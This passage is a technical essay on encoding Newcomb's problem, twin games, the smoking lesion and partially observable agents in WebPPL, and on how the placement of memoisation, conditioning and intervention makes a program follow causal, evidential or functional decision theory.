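According to the WebPPL documentation, `mem` keeps its stored values only for the current execution, so both calls in one run get the same action and the next run draws a new one. In *Memoization in Numpyro*, a post on a forum for the Python probabilistic programming library NumPyro, stuhlmueller asked for a feature with the same two properties. Both properties are necessary. If the stored value survived from one run to the next, every run would repeat the first draw and the query would report that action as certain. WebPPL also has `cache`, which is meant for deterministic functions and is unlikely to suit a random one.

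A programmer can get the same result without `mem` by calling `decide()` once, storing the value as `output`, and using it for both the forecast and the action. Using `predict(output)` instead of `output` for the forecast restores the 10 percent error rate.

None of this settles how the agent chooses, because the standard nested program doesn't get its candidate action from `decide`. The candidate arrives as `option`, and the programmer has to say what it replaces. With the memoised function and a perfect predictor, there are three plausible ways to write the inner query:

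| Use of the candidate in the inner query | Score for opaque box only | Score for both boxes | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the action's call, leave the forecast's call alone | 2.69 | 3.69 | CDT |
| Run both calls, condition on the action equalling the candidate | 10 | 1 | EDT |
| Replace both calls | 10 | 1 | FDT |

Without `mem`, the EDT scores become 2.69 for taking only the opaque box and 3.69 for taking both boxes, because the action is no longer evidence about the forecast. The CDT and FDT scores do not change.

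### A predictor with a separate copy of the agent

In those examples, the predictor simulated program (a), which knows nothing about predictors. An agent that models its own predictor faithfully has to call itself, with a limit on the depth so that the simulation ends:

```
var agent = function(depth) {
  return choose(function(option) {
    return expectation(Infer(function() {
      var forecast = (depth === 0) ? uniformDraw(actions)
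                                   : sample(agent(depth - 1));
      return payoff(forecast, option);
    }));
  });
};
```

At depth 0 the forecast is a coin flip, so one-boxing scores 5, two-boxing scores 6, and the agent two-boxes with probability 0.731. At depth 1 the simulated agent one-boxes with probability 0.269, so the scores are 2.69 and 3.69, and the agent two-boxes with the same probability. Every further layer gives the same result. The forecast comes from the same function that makes the choice, and the agent models that forecast accurately, but it still follows CDT because the candidate action is passed to `payoff` and never to the nested call.

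*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) describes this trap in general terms. It models Newcomb's problem as a program `world()` that calls `agent()` twice, once to fill the box and once to take the boxes. Neither program has any parameters, so their code alone determines what they return. In a second version, the predictor instead runs `agent2()`, which is known to return the same answer as `agent()` but may have entirely different code. An agent that identifies what it controls by searching the code for calls to itself will find the line that takes the boxes but miss the line that fills the box.

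His third version, `world3(action)`, receives the action as a parameter, while `agent2()` still determines what is in the box. The problem is the same, but the parameter can lead the agent to count only the parameter's effects. The scoring function in the standard nested program has this form. If the predictor is a separately written copy of the agent, its forecast is fixed inside the inner query, so two-boxing scores 1 higher than one-boxing.

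A commenter proposed running the world's code with the call to the agent replaced by each candidate action in turn. Nesov replied that this fails in the version with `agent2()`, where replacing calls to `agent()` doesn't change the predictor. Conditioning on the action also fails if both programs are deterministic, because there are no runs in which the agent takes an action other than the one it always takes.

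Nesov's own view is that the agent should work out the dependence from the definitions of itself and the world, instead of being given it in the problem statement. It would do this by proving statements such as "if `agent()` returns 1, the world returns 1,000,000, and if it returns 2, the world returns 1,000". The agent would then return 1, because that half of the statement has the better payoff. This makes the first condition true and the second false, so the second half is only vacuously true.

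The method fails if the agent proves too early that it won't take some action, because any payoff then follows from the assumption that it does. In the comments, Nesov mentions a rule that guards against this by having the agent immediately take any action it has proved it won't take. A WebPPL query, by contrast, runs programs and counts the results, and it can't detect that two differently written functions always agree. The programmer has to know that they agree and make both use the same value.

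### Searching over policies instead of actions

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) separates twins, who run similar decision functions, from a predictor, whose own function takes the agent's function as an input. WebPPL can express the predictor's case directly, because functions can be arguments. The world becomes a program that receives a policy, meaning a complete rule for choosing, and calls it wherever something depends on it:

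```
var environment = function(policy) {
  var forecast = predict(policy());
  var action = policy();
  return payoff(forecast, action);
};

var scorePolicy = function(option) {
  var policy = function() { return option; };
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    return environment(policy);
  }));
};
```

The agent scores each policy by running the world with it and chooses the one with the best result. Here the candidates are "always one-box" and "always two-box", which score 9 and 2. This formulation of FDT needs only a search and a function that the world calls twice, with no special operator for interventions on logical facts. For constant policies it does the same calculation as program (e), but it is easier to audit because the forecast visibly depends on the policy and not on the physical act.

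It also handles random policies. If a policy one-boxes with probability r, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.1 + 0.8r, so the policy earns 10 × (0.1 + 0.8r) + (1 − r) = 2 + 7r on average, which is highest at r = 1. Memoising the policy would not change this average, because the 10 depends only on the forecast and the 1 only on the action.

Policy search still has Nesov's problem. If the first line of `environment` calls a separate copy of the agent instead of `policy`, changing the policy no longer changes the forecast, and the search picks two-boxing. Policy search gives FDT's answer only if the programmer has already found every place where the agent's function runs.

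Yudkowsky and Soares raise another difficulty when they discuss a variant of FDT that searches over decision functions and imitates the best one. The agent really runs the search, so a predictor forecasts what the search will return, not what "always one-box" would return, since nobody runs that policy by itself. To score "always one-box" at 9, the agent has to imagine that predictors of the search forecast as if it behaved like that policy. The call `predict(policy())` builds in this assumption, which is reasonable for a predictor who cares only about the final choice but wrong for one who rewards agents for not searching.

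The same environment gives CDT if the forecast calls the policy as before but the action is overwritten afterwards, while the program is running. For an agent with a one-boxing policy, the box is full with probability 0.9. Leaving the action alone yields 9, and changing it to two-boxing yields 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10. For an agent with a two-boxing policy, leaving the action alone yields 2, and changing it to one-boxing yields 1. Two-boxing yields 1 more in both cases.

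A physical equivalent would be a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the agent's hardware after the predictor has left. The disagreement between CDT and FDT is therefore about the environment. Two-boxing is correct if something can change the action at run time in a way the predictor can't foresee, and one-boxing is correct if the agent can only be a policy that the predictor has already examined.

This describes the two calculations accurately but makes the dispute sound more factual than it is. A causal decision theorist can agree that no cosmic ray is coming, that one-boxers average 9 and that two-boxers average 2, and still recommend two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the imagined scenarios as tools for comparing actions, not as beliefs about what could happen. They cite the causal decision theorist James Joyce for the view that decision theories differ on the standpoint from which an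 agent should evaluate its actions. Two people who accept the same `environment` code can therefore still disagree about where to insert the candidate.

### The decision and the rule that produces it

The graphs of MacDermott and colleagues state that disagreement exactly, because they have separate variables for a decision and for the rule behind it. Each ordinary variable gets an extra parent, its mechanism, which sets how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of the decision D is the decision rule, R below. The prediction P also has a mechanism, which depends on R because the predictor has studied the agent. Utility U depends on D and P:

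```
R → D → U
R → mechanism of P → P → U

EDT:  E[ U | D = d ]
CDT:  E[ U | do(D = d) ]
FDT:  E[ U | do(R = r) ]
```

Conditioning on D gives the agent evidence about R and therefore about the prediction, so EDT one-boxes. Intervening on D cuts the arrow from R to D, so D carries no information about the prediction and CDT two-boxes. Intervening on R changes both the decision and the prediction, so FDT one-boxes.

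In these terms, program (e) computes FDT's formula if `option` stands for R, and CDT's formula on a graph with a false arrow if `option` stands for D. MacDermott and colleagues recommend that accurate predictions always depend on the rule and not on the decision, partly to avoid circularity. If the agent could see the forecast before choosing, program (e) would have to compute the action before the forecast and the forecast before the action.

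A game between twins shows that choosing a rule is not quite enough to make an agent follow FDT. Two agents with identical source code each cooperate or defect. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the cooperator gets 0. These are the payoffs of the two-box problem, with the twin's move in place of the forecast. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

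What happens when one agent's rule changes? On a physical view of causation, the shared source code is a common cause of both rules, and changing how one copy compiles leaves the other alone. On a logical view, the change applies to every copy, so the twin's rule changes too. MacDermott and colleagues work out what this means for each theory:

| | Newcomb's problem | Game against a twin |
|---|---|---|
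| EDT | One-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Defect |
| CDT applied to the rule | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | One-box | Cooperate |

The causal agent that chooses a rule will one-box because the predictor examined that rule, so the rule physically influences the prediction. The agent defects against its twin because one copy's rule has no physical influence on the other's.

A policy search can implement either row. If the line that sets the twin's move calls `policy()`, cooperation scores 10 and defection scores 1. If it calls a function that the program draws separately, with a 50% chance of cooperating, cooperation scores 5 and defection scores 6. A programmer who passes the same `policy` to both players has adopted the logical view, perhaps without noticing.

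That view faces what MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's epistemic problem. An experimenter can estimate the effects of actions or rules by assigning them at random, but nobody knows, even in principle, what experiment would show how the world would look if every instance of some code had compiled differently. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise consider how to discover such dependences perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

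MacDermott and colleagues suggest that conditioning on the rule can probably replace intervening on it, because conditioning needs only observed correlations and seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers consider doubtful, such as the smoking case. If a program draws the rule from a prior and gives it no parents, conditioning and intervening on the rule give the same result, by the same proof as for actions.

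### The objection that the boxes are already filled

A defender of CDT will object to program (e) however it is read. The predictor has gone, so neither choosing a rule nor choosing an action can now change what is in the opaque box. On this view, the scores of 9 and 2 correctly describe how one-boxers and two-boxers fare, but an agent facing the boxes needs to know how much each act would yield, and two-boxing always yields 1 more than one-boxing.

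One-boxers win more money, but this doesn't persuade the defender of two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the standard reply to Joyce, which is that the predictor rewards people for an irrational predisposition, and a rational agent who meets such a predictor is unlucky rather than mistaken. They answer that the predictor ignores how agents reach their decisions and responds only to what it expects them to choose, so any agent can collect the prize by predictably taking one box.

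They also reject holding a competent forecast fixed while imagining a different action. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. For the same reason, an FDT agent who is nearly certain that the box is full still doesn't take the second one. If it two-boxed, its decision function would have returned "both", and the predictor would probably have left the box empty.

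The reply has a weakness, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. If a deterministic function returns "opaque only", it is logically impossible for it to return "both", and there is no satisfactory theory of what would be true if it did. Program (e) can still run because the programmer supplied an answer for that case in the line that computes the forecast from `option`.

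## Where condition statements are placed: constraints and observations

In program (e) the forecast depends on the action, and in program (b) both depend on a disposition. A programmer who doesn't want to choose a direction can draw the forecast and the action separately, then use a `condition` line to discard every run in which they differ. This correlates them without making either the cause of the other. The earlier proof that EDT and CDT agree about a parentless action doesn't cover such programs.

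### A forecast and an action that must agree

Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, formalise EDT in this way. They state their theory in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but they also supply a short program in the language Haskell. Translated into WebPPL, with the payoffs of the two-box problem, its inner query becomes program (f):

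```
var scoreF = function(option) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var action = uniformDraw(actions);
    var forecast = uniformDraw(actions);
    condition(forecast === action);
    condition(action === option);
    return payoff(forecast, action);
  }));
};
```

The two draws have four equally likely combinations. The constraint `forecast === action` keeps two of them, and `action === option` keeps one of those. The remaining run has a full box and pays 10 when the option is one-boxing, but has an empty box and pays 1 when it is two-boxing. The program therefore recommends one-boxing, as Di Lavore and Román's version does with a prize of 100.

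Only a quarter of the probability remains for each candidate. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, call this remaining total the "validity". It equals Zhang and Amin's model evidence, and rescaling removes it before program (f) averages the payoffs.

Di Lavore and Román also describe EDT in words, as prescribing the action we would observe ourselves to have taken in the best possible outcome. Read literally, this is a single query that conditions on the best payoff and returns the action. With a perfect predictor, that query returns one-boxing too, because nobody gets 11. With a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, it returns two-boxing, because only two-boxers get 11. Their code avoids this result by averaging the payoffs of each action.

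It is less clear what an intervention would be in program (f). If a programmer overwrites the line that draws the action but keeps the constraint, the scores are still 10 and 1, because the constraint still discards every run in which the forecast differs from the action. If the programmer also removes the constraint, the scores are 5 and 6. A causal decision theorist wants 5 and 6, since the candidate action shouldn't change the probability of a full box. But the code does not show whether an intervention removes the constraint. As Everitt and colleagues note, the do-operator is defined only once someone has specified a causal graph. Di Lavore and Román leave the comparison with other decision theories to later work.

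They also apply their method to the smoking lesion, in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking adds 1 to the score and cancer subtracts 1,000. They point out a tacit assumption in the problem, that wanting to smoke is correlated with smoking. Suppose half the population has the gene, the desire matches the gene nine times in ten, and people smoke exactly when they want to. Smoking then scores 0.9 × (−999) + 0.1 × 1 = −899, and refraining scores 0.1 × (−1,000) = −100. Their method recommends refraining, even though smoking does no harm in this world. They acknowledge that EDT needs careful modelling here. The code, like program (e), treats a gene and a predictor the same way.

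### The same constraint in two different queries

Moving a constraint from the inner query to the outer one can reverse the agent's choice. The code below shows this with a softer constraint and an uneven prior. The box is full with probability 0.2 before any constraint applies. The function `match` multiplies a run's weight by 0.9 if the forecast and the action agree and by 0.1 if they differ.

```
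var drawForecast = function() {
  return flip(0.2) ? 'opaque only' : 'both';
};

var match = function(forecast, action) {
  factor(Math.log(forecast === action ? 0.9 : 0.1));
};
```

Program (g) puts the constraint in the inner query and uses the usual outer query, `choose`:

```
var scoreG = function(option) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var forecast = drawForecast();
    match(forecast, option);
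    return payoff(forecast, option);
  }));
};
```

Program (h) puts the constraint in the outer query, and its inner query draws the forecast again:

```
var scoreFresh = function(option) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    return payoff(drawForecast(), option);
  }));
};

var programH = function() {
  return Infer(function() {
    var action = uniformDraw(actions);
    var forecast = drawForecast();
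    match(forecast, action);
    factor(alpha * scoreFresh(action));
    return action;
  });
};
```

The constraint gives the same weights in both programs:

| Action | Box full | Box empty | Total | Probability that the box is full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.692 |
| Both boxes | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.027 |

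Program (g) uses the last column. One-boxing scores 6.92 and two-boxing scores 0.27 + 1 = 1.27, which are EDT's scores for this model. With `alpha` at 1, the program therefore one-boxes more than 99 percent of the time.

Program (h) uses the column of totals. Its inner query knows nothing of the constraint and returns 2 for one-boxing and 3 for two-boxing. The outer query multiplies the weights of the actions by 0.26 and 0.74:

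```
P(both) = 0.74 × e^3 / (0.26 × e^2 + 0.74 × e^3) = 0.886
```

Without the constraint, the probability of two-boxing would be 0.731. The line that makes program (g) one-box makes program (h) two-box more often.

For each action, the constraint produces a revised belief about the box and a validity. Di Lavore and colleagues define rescaling to return both, so no information is lost. The inner query of program (g) returns an average based on the revised belief and drops the validity. Program (h) keeps the validity, but its inner query uses the original belief about the box.

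So program (h) has CDT's scores and an altered action prior. The new prior does describe something, namely how many agents would take each action in a world where most boxes are empty and choices usually match the forecast. The program treats this as a habit of its own. How much the habit matters depends on the prior for the box:

| Prior that the box is full | Scores in program (g), one-boxing and two-boxing | Two-boxing in program (g) | Two-boxing in program (h) |
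|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.92 and 1.27 | 0.004 | 0.886 |
| 0.5 | 9 and 2 | 0.001 | 0.731 |
| 0.8 | 9.73 and 4.08 | 0.004 | 0.489 |

At 0.5, both actions have the same validity, so the constraint in program (h) has no effect. At 0.8, the program two-boxes 98 percent of the time with `alpha` at 5, although it appears to favor neither action.

The table also shows that a forecast can match 90 percent of choices overall without being right 90 percent of the time about each choice. When the prior is 0.2 and the action prior is uniform, the forecast agrees with 90 percent of all choices, but with 69 percent of one-boxing choices and 97 percent of two-boxing choices. The scores of 9 and 2 appear only when the prior is 0.5.

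A programmer might also keep the constraint in the outer query and pass that query's forecast directly to `payoff`. This version has the same fault as program (d), and it again one-boxes with probability 0.77 whether the box is usually full or usually empty.

### What exactly the agent has observed

Agent programs also use `condition` for observations, and the statement has to reflect how the agent came to observe what it did. Di Lavore and colleagues illustrate this with "Monty Fall", Rosenthal's variant of the Monty Hall puzzle. In both versions, the player sees a goat behind the left door. In the original, the host knowingly avoids the car, so the program simulates his choice and conditions on his having opened the left door. In the variant, the host slips on a banana peel and knocks the left door open by accident, so the program conditions only on the car not being behind it. The two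 remaining doors are then equally likely to hide the car, and switching no longer helps.

The timing of an observation also matters. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether the prize is there before it chooses. Suppose a full and an empty box start out equally likely and the 90 percent match applies. If the agent updates on what it sees before choosing, `scoreG` needs one more line, `condition(forecast === seen)`, where `seen` is the forecast that the contents reveal. With a full box, one-boxing scores 10 and two-boxing scores 11. With an empty box, the scores are 0 and 1. The `match` line no longer affects the agent's belief about the box, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes.

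Di Lavore and Román reach the opposite conclusion, that EDT still one-boxes in the transparent problem, which they call perhaps surprising. Their agent can see the forecast, but the score conditions only on the action and its agreement with the forecast, not on the contents the agent has seen. The score for one-boxing is therefore the average payoff of one-boxers, as estimated by someone who hasn't looked at the box. EDT normally uses the agent's beliefs at the time of the choice, which here include the contents of the box, so this result fits an agent who decides before looking better than one who has already seen a full box. Under their exact equality constraint, no run contains both a full box and two-boxing, so an agent who conditioned on seeing a full box could not compute a score for two-boxing.

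An agent that decides before looking needs a plan that covers both sights. This is a policy search with the observation as an input:

```
var scorePlan = function(plan) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var forecast = uniformDraw(actions);
    var action = plan(forecast);
    match(forecast, action);
    return payoff(forecast, action);
  }));
};
```

The table scores four plans, once with this constraint and once with a predictor. The predictor runs the plan to find out what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and is right 90 percent of the time.

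| Plan | Constraint between forecast and action | Predictor runs the plan on a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 9 | 9 |
| Always two-box | 2 | 2 |
| One-box only if the box is full | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| One-box only if the box is empty | 5.5 | 1.1 |

Plans that ignore the observation get the same scores either way, but the plan to one-box only if the box is full does not. Its action matches the forecast whether the box is full or empty, so the constraint favours neither case and the score is the average of 10 and 1, which is 5.5. A predictor who runs the plan fills the box 90 percent of the time, so the plan earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. The constraint can't represent this predictor because it has no direction. Anyone who needs to handle such plans has to specify how the box gets filled.

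Deciding in advance yields more on average here, since an agent that updates first and takes both boxes averages only 2. But an agent that planned to one-box and then sees the full box can get 1 more by taking both. If it sees an empty box, sticking to "always one-box" gets it nothing instead of 1. A program that calls its scoring function again after looking will therefore abandon the plan.

Everitt and colleagues study a related problem in which the agent may look in the box before choosing. They accept only time-consistent plans, meaning plans that still score best at each later step. Their evidential agents choose not to look because they know they would take both boxes if they did. Leike and Everitt published the calculation as a Python notebook, using Newcomb's usual payoffs and a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time. These agents value one-boxing without looking at 990,000.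 Once they have seen a full box, they value one-boxing at 1,000,000 and two-boxing at 1,001,000.

Di Lavore and Román do condition on a whole strategy in another example, a version of Death in Damascus in which the merchant may toss a coin. The merchant is equally likely to be one who flees, one who stays or one who tosses a coin. Death knows the merchant's kind but can't foresee the coin, so he guesses at random when facing a coin-tosser. If survival is worth 1,000 and the journey costs 1, fleeing scores −1, staying scores 0 and tossing the coin scores 499.5. A program that conditioned on the merchant's city instead would score Damascus at 166.7 and Aleppo at 165.7. Each city contains some coin-tossers, so conditioning on the city mixes them with merchants whom Death predicts perfectly, and the program can't recommend tossing the coin.

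### What an agent learns from its own past actions

When an agent acts several times, each action becomes part of its history. Evans and colleagues have a standard program for an agent who can't see the full state of the world, known in computer science as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. After each step, the agent revises its belief about the state with a function of this form:

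```
var updateBelief = function(belief, observation, action) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var state = sample(belief);
    var nextState = transition(state, action);
    condition(observe(nextState) === observation);
    return nextState;
  });
};
```

The query draws a possible state from the old belief and simulates what the action would do in that state. It then simulates what the agent would see in the resulting state and keeps the run only if this matches what the agent really saw. The surviving states form the new belief:

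```
b'(s')  is proportional to  P(o | s') × [ sum over s of  T(s' | s, a) × b(s) ]
```

*Beliefs*, a textbook chapter on such agents, likewise describes methods that update on the observation and the action taken. The action affects the update because it changes the state. It is passed in as an argument, as in the standard nested program, and no line accounts for how likely the agent was to choose it in each state. The agent therefore learns from what it saw after acting, but not from the fact that it chose that action.

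The standard update is correct in most POMDPs. The agent's choice depends on its belief, and the belief depends only on earlier observations and actions, so an agent who remembers those already has any information its choice could reveal. The update is wrong if the state influences the choice in some other way, as with the parasite that attracts people to cats. In the example from Everitt and colleagues, half the population is infected, and 80 percent of the infected pet a kitten but only 20 percent of the healthy do. An infection lowers utility by 10, and suppose a cure lowers it by 6. A person who has just petted a kitten should now think an infection 80 percent likely, expect to lose 8 without the cure, and take it. The standard update leaves the probability at 50 percent and the expected loss at 5, so the agent declines the cure.

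All of the agents that Everitt and colleagues define treat past actions as evidence about the hidden state, including the causal one. They give three rules for choosing in sequence, which differ in what the agent conditions on when it forecasts its next observation:

| Rule | Belief about the hidden state depends on |
|---|---|
| Causal | Past observations and past actions |
| Action-evidential | The same, and the next action |
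| Policy-evidential | The same, and all the later actions in the plan |

To make `updateBelief` follow the causal rule, a programmer would have to add a line that weights each state by how likely it made the past action. In the two-box problem where the hidden state is a disposition, this line is `condition(drawAction(state) === action)`.

That line also affects planning, because the agent of Evans and colleagues calls `updateBelief` to work out what it would believe after each imagined action. Suppose the agent takes the boxes now but receives the contents one step later, and sees nothing informative in between. With the extra line, an agent that imagines one-boxing predicts that it will then believe the box is full with probability 0.9. One-boxing therefore scores 9 and two-boxing scores 2. The formula for the causal rule gives the same result, because the choice of boxes is a past action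 by the time of the payment and so counts as evidence. An agent following the causal rule therefore takes both boxes if the payment is immediate and one box if it comes a step later.

The paper's two-step examples don't show this, because their first action is equally likely in every hidden state. The standard program scores one-boxing 5 and two-boxing 6 no matter when the payment comes, so it is more consistently causal than the published causal rule. A programmer who wants a causal agent that still learns from its own behaviour can use the extra line to update on actions the agent has already taken and leave that line out of planning.

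### A doctor, a kitten and three rules

One of the problems in the paper separates all three rules. The agent may have the parasite, with probability 0.5, and first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes it. An infected agent who stays away falls sick at once with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten. A healthy agent who stays away always meets a kitten. The agent then chooses whether to pet it. The infected do so 80 percent of the time and the healthy 20 percent. Sickness costs 10 and petting is worth 1. Leike and Everitt give these values, here as decimals:

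| Plan | Causal | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Stay away, pet the kitten | −4.40 | −6.07 | −6.89 |
| Stay away, don't pet it | −5 | −4.29 | −3.55 |

The causal agent sees the doctor, and would pet a kitten if it met one. Meeting a kitten lowers the probability of infection to 1/6, and petting doesn't change it. The action-evidential agent also sees the doctor, but would leave a kitten alone, because not petting lowers the probability further, to 1/21. The policy-evidential agent stays away from the doctor because, even before meeting a kitten, it takes its plan not to pet one as evidence that it is probably healthy.

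The standard program makes the same choice as the causal agent. Seeing the doctor scores −4, and staying away scores −4.40 if the agent is certain to pet the kitten. With `alpha` at 1, the agent expects to pet the kitten only 73 percent of the time, so staying away scores −4.56. Adding the extra line to the program's belief update would make no difference, because infected and healthy agents are equally likely to see the doctor in the model.

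The two evidential rules differ in the same way that putting a constraint in separate queries differs from putting it in one query. The action-evidential rule rescales the probabilities at every step, so a later choice can't change the probability of falling sick immediately, which stays at 0.4. The policy-evidential rule includes the later choice in the same calculation as the first observation, which lowers that probability to 10/31 (about 0.32).

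However, this lower figure depends on a technical detail. The model requires two actions in every history, so an agent who has already fallen sick takes an empty second action, which has two equally likely versions. The plan specifies one of them, so conditioning on the plan halves the weight of the histories in which the agent falls sick at once. If the game ended with the sickness instead, the weights for staying away and not petting would be:

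```
Infected, sick at once:           0.5 × 0.8        = 0.40
Infected, leaves the kitten:      0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2  = 0.02
Healthy, leaves the kitten:       0.5 × 0.8        = 0.40
```

The probability of infection would be 0.42/0.82, or 0.51, and the plan would score −5.12. The policy-evidential agent would then see the doctor.

Everitt and colleagues explain the agent's reasoning differently, as learning from what it would do if it met a kitten. A program can express this by drawing the agent's attitude to kittens and conditioning on it at the start of the run, before anyone falls sick. Infected agents who would leave a kitten alone make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all agents, and healthy ones make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the probability of infection given that attitude is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Staying away then scores −2, and the agent avoids the doctor whether or not the game continues after the sickness.

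## Whether drawing the action from a prior makes it an intervention

Almost every agent program so far has drawn its candidate action with the line `var action = uniformDraw(actions)`. Taken literally, this line describes an agent that is equally likely to take one box or two before it deliberates. Most programmers use it only to make the query try each action. The draw has no parents, like a variable set by intervention in a causal graph, but whether this makes the program's decision theory causal depends on what the draw stands for.

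### The draw as a list of options

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think that probabilities for one's own options have no place in choosing between them. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz critically examines two arguments for this view in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* The first is that if a probability is the rate at which someone would bet, then an agent has no meaningful probability for its own action, because it can act to win the bet whenever the gain is worth it.

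Suppose Tom values the Italian restaurant at 3.2 and the French one at 5.3, and always takes the better option. Someone offers him a bet that pays 1 if he eats Italian and costs 0.1 if he doesn't. He declines, because 3.2 + 1 is less than 5.3. Offered a bet that pays 3 or costs 3, he accepts and eats Italian, because 3.2 + 3 is more than 5.3. He has turned down odds of ten to one and accepted even odds on the same event. His bets reveal the gap of 2.1 between the restaurants but not what he expected to do.

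The other argument is that such probabilities are useless for choosing. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, his reply to Rabinowicz, Levi says that this is the claim he and Spohn share, and that neither of them thinks betting rates for options are contradictory without further assumptions.

The standard nested program partly supports Levi, because the action prior doesn't affect the inner scores. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action, like `maxEUAgent`, needs only a list of actions. In `softMaxAgent`, however, the way the programmer lists the actions affects their probabilities. In the two-box problem with an independent box, the program two-boxes with probability 0.731. If the programmer splits "both boxes" into "both, visible box first" and "both, opaque box first", the probability of taking both rises to 0.845, although the decision problem is the same.

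If drawing the action from a prior only lists the available actions, it can't make the program causal. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) start with decision models, which map actions to distributions over outcomes without additional causal assumptions. They then look for assumptions, especially symmetries, that would justify treating the actions as interventions. The inner query is a decision model of this kind. To call it causal, a programmer has to claim that it describes what each action would bring about.

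### The draw as a belief

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek argues that people can have probabilities for their own options while deliberating. He answers opposing arguments from agency, betting and decision theory, among others, and suggests many theoretical roles for such probabilities. Liu and Price defend a version of Levi's thesis, but they list Ahmed, Joyce and Rabinowicz among those who think the case against these probabilities is weak or clearly wrong.

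If the draw is a belief, it should include what the agent knows about itself, so a uniform draw is a poor belief for almost any agent. Tom's program starts with a 50 percent chance of French food and ends with 89 percent. If Tom knows how he chooses, he should start at 89 percent. But using 89 percent in the draw raises the result to 98.5 percent, and using 98.5 percent raises it to 99.8 percent. Each round has the same effect as adding 1 to `alpha`.

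For the prior to match the program's output, the choice rule requires:

```
prior(a) = prior(a) × e^(alpha × EU(a)) / Z
```

Here Z is the total over all actions. If prior(a) is above 0, it cancels, leaving e^(alpha × EU(a)) = Z, so every action with a positive prior must have the same score. The action prior can therefore be an accurate belief about the final choice only if the agent is certain what it will do, or is indifferent between all the actions it might take. A programmer who agrees with Hájek should put the agent's expectations about itself in the world model, where they can inform its forecasts. In the outer draw, those expectations act as a habit, like Alice's fondness for the first bar.

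Self-knowledge can also give the action a parent. If an agent knows that it usually acts on its disposition, and the predictor reads that disposition, then an accurate model draws the action with `drawAction(disposition)`. Treating the prior as the agent's belief about its own action can therefore be a reason to replace the parentless draw that made the program look causal.

### One formula with two kinds of event

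Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the debate between evidential and causal decision theorists is misplaced. In their view, both sides can use the same formula:

```
V = sum over o of  U(o) × P(o | E)
```

The dispute is about whether E should be the event that the agent takes both boxes or the event of an action to bring this about. Stern (2019) explains in *Decision and Intervention* that an agent that maximises conditional expected utility follows CDT's advice if it represents itself as intervening and EDT's advice if it doesn't. Meek and Glymour take no position on whether an agent should represent itself as intervening.

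In causal graphs, the intervention is an extra variable that determines the act and has no causes in the model. The query below adds one to the disposition model. The agent intervenes half the time and otherwise acts on its disposition:

```
var scoreSwitch = function(test) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var disposition = uniformDraw(actions);
    var intervening = flip(0.5);
    var setting = uniformDraw(actions);
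    var action = intervening ? setting : drawAction(disposition);
    condition(test(intervening, action));
    return payoff(disposition, action);
  }));
};
```

The argument `test` is a function that checks what the agent did. Three different tests give three pairs of scores:

| Runs that the query keeps | Score for opaque box only | Score for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent intervened to take the candidate action | 5 | 6 |
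| The agent took the candidate action without intervening | 9 | 2 |
| The agent took the candidate action, either way | 7 | 4 |

The last row describes an agent that isn't sure whether it is intervening. If it intervenes with probability i, one-boxing scores 9 − 4i and two-boxing scores 2 + 4i, so one-boxing scores higher when i is below 7/8.

The outer draw in the standard nested program resembles `setting` because it has no parents and fixes the action. On Meek and Glymour's account, the program is causal if the agent's real choice is also like `setting`. If the real choice is more like `drawAction(disposition)`, the program represents the agent as intervening when the agent isn't. A programmer can write the same `uniformDraw` line in both cases, so the line isn't evidence of which applies.

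### Why a choice may not be an intervention

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that the interventions Meek and Glymour need may not exist. Suppose the agent's make-up fully determines its choice, and the predictor errs only because it has imperfect access to that make-up. Then nothing independent of the make-up can change the action, so there is no intervention in the technical sense, but the agent still faces a decision. Schwarz points out that almost nobody thinks robots' choices are free from causes, yet many people study decision theory to program robots.

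Even if such an independent influence exists, it may be the wrong thing to condition on. Schwarz imagines random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles that sometimes cause one-boxing. These fluctuations qualify as interventions because they are independent of the agent's disposition, but the agent doesn't control them. The random number that turns a softmax agent's 73 percent tendency into a definite action is similar. Scoring one-boxing by conditioning on a number that happens to produce it would treat a chance event as the agent's decision.

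Schwarz credits a further objection to a 2017 paper by Stern. It applies directly to programs that draw the action from a prior, and takes three lines of code to reproduce:

```
var rate = flip(0.5) ? 0.9 : 0.1;
var oneBox = flip(rate);
var full = flip(rate);
```

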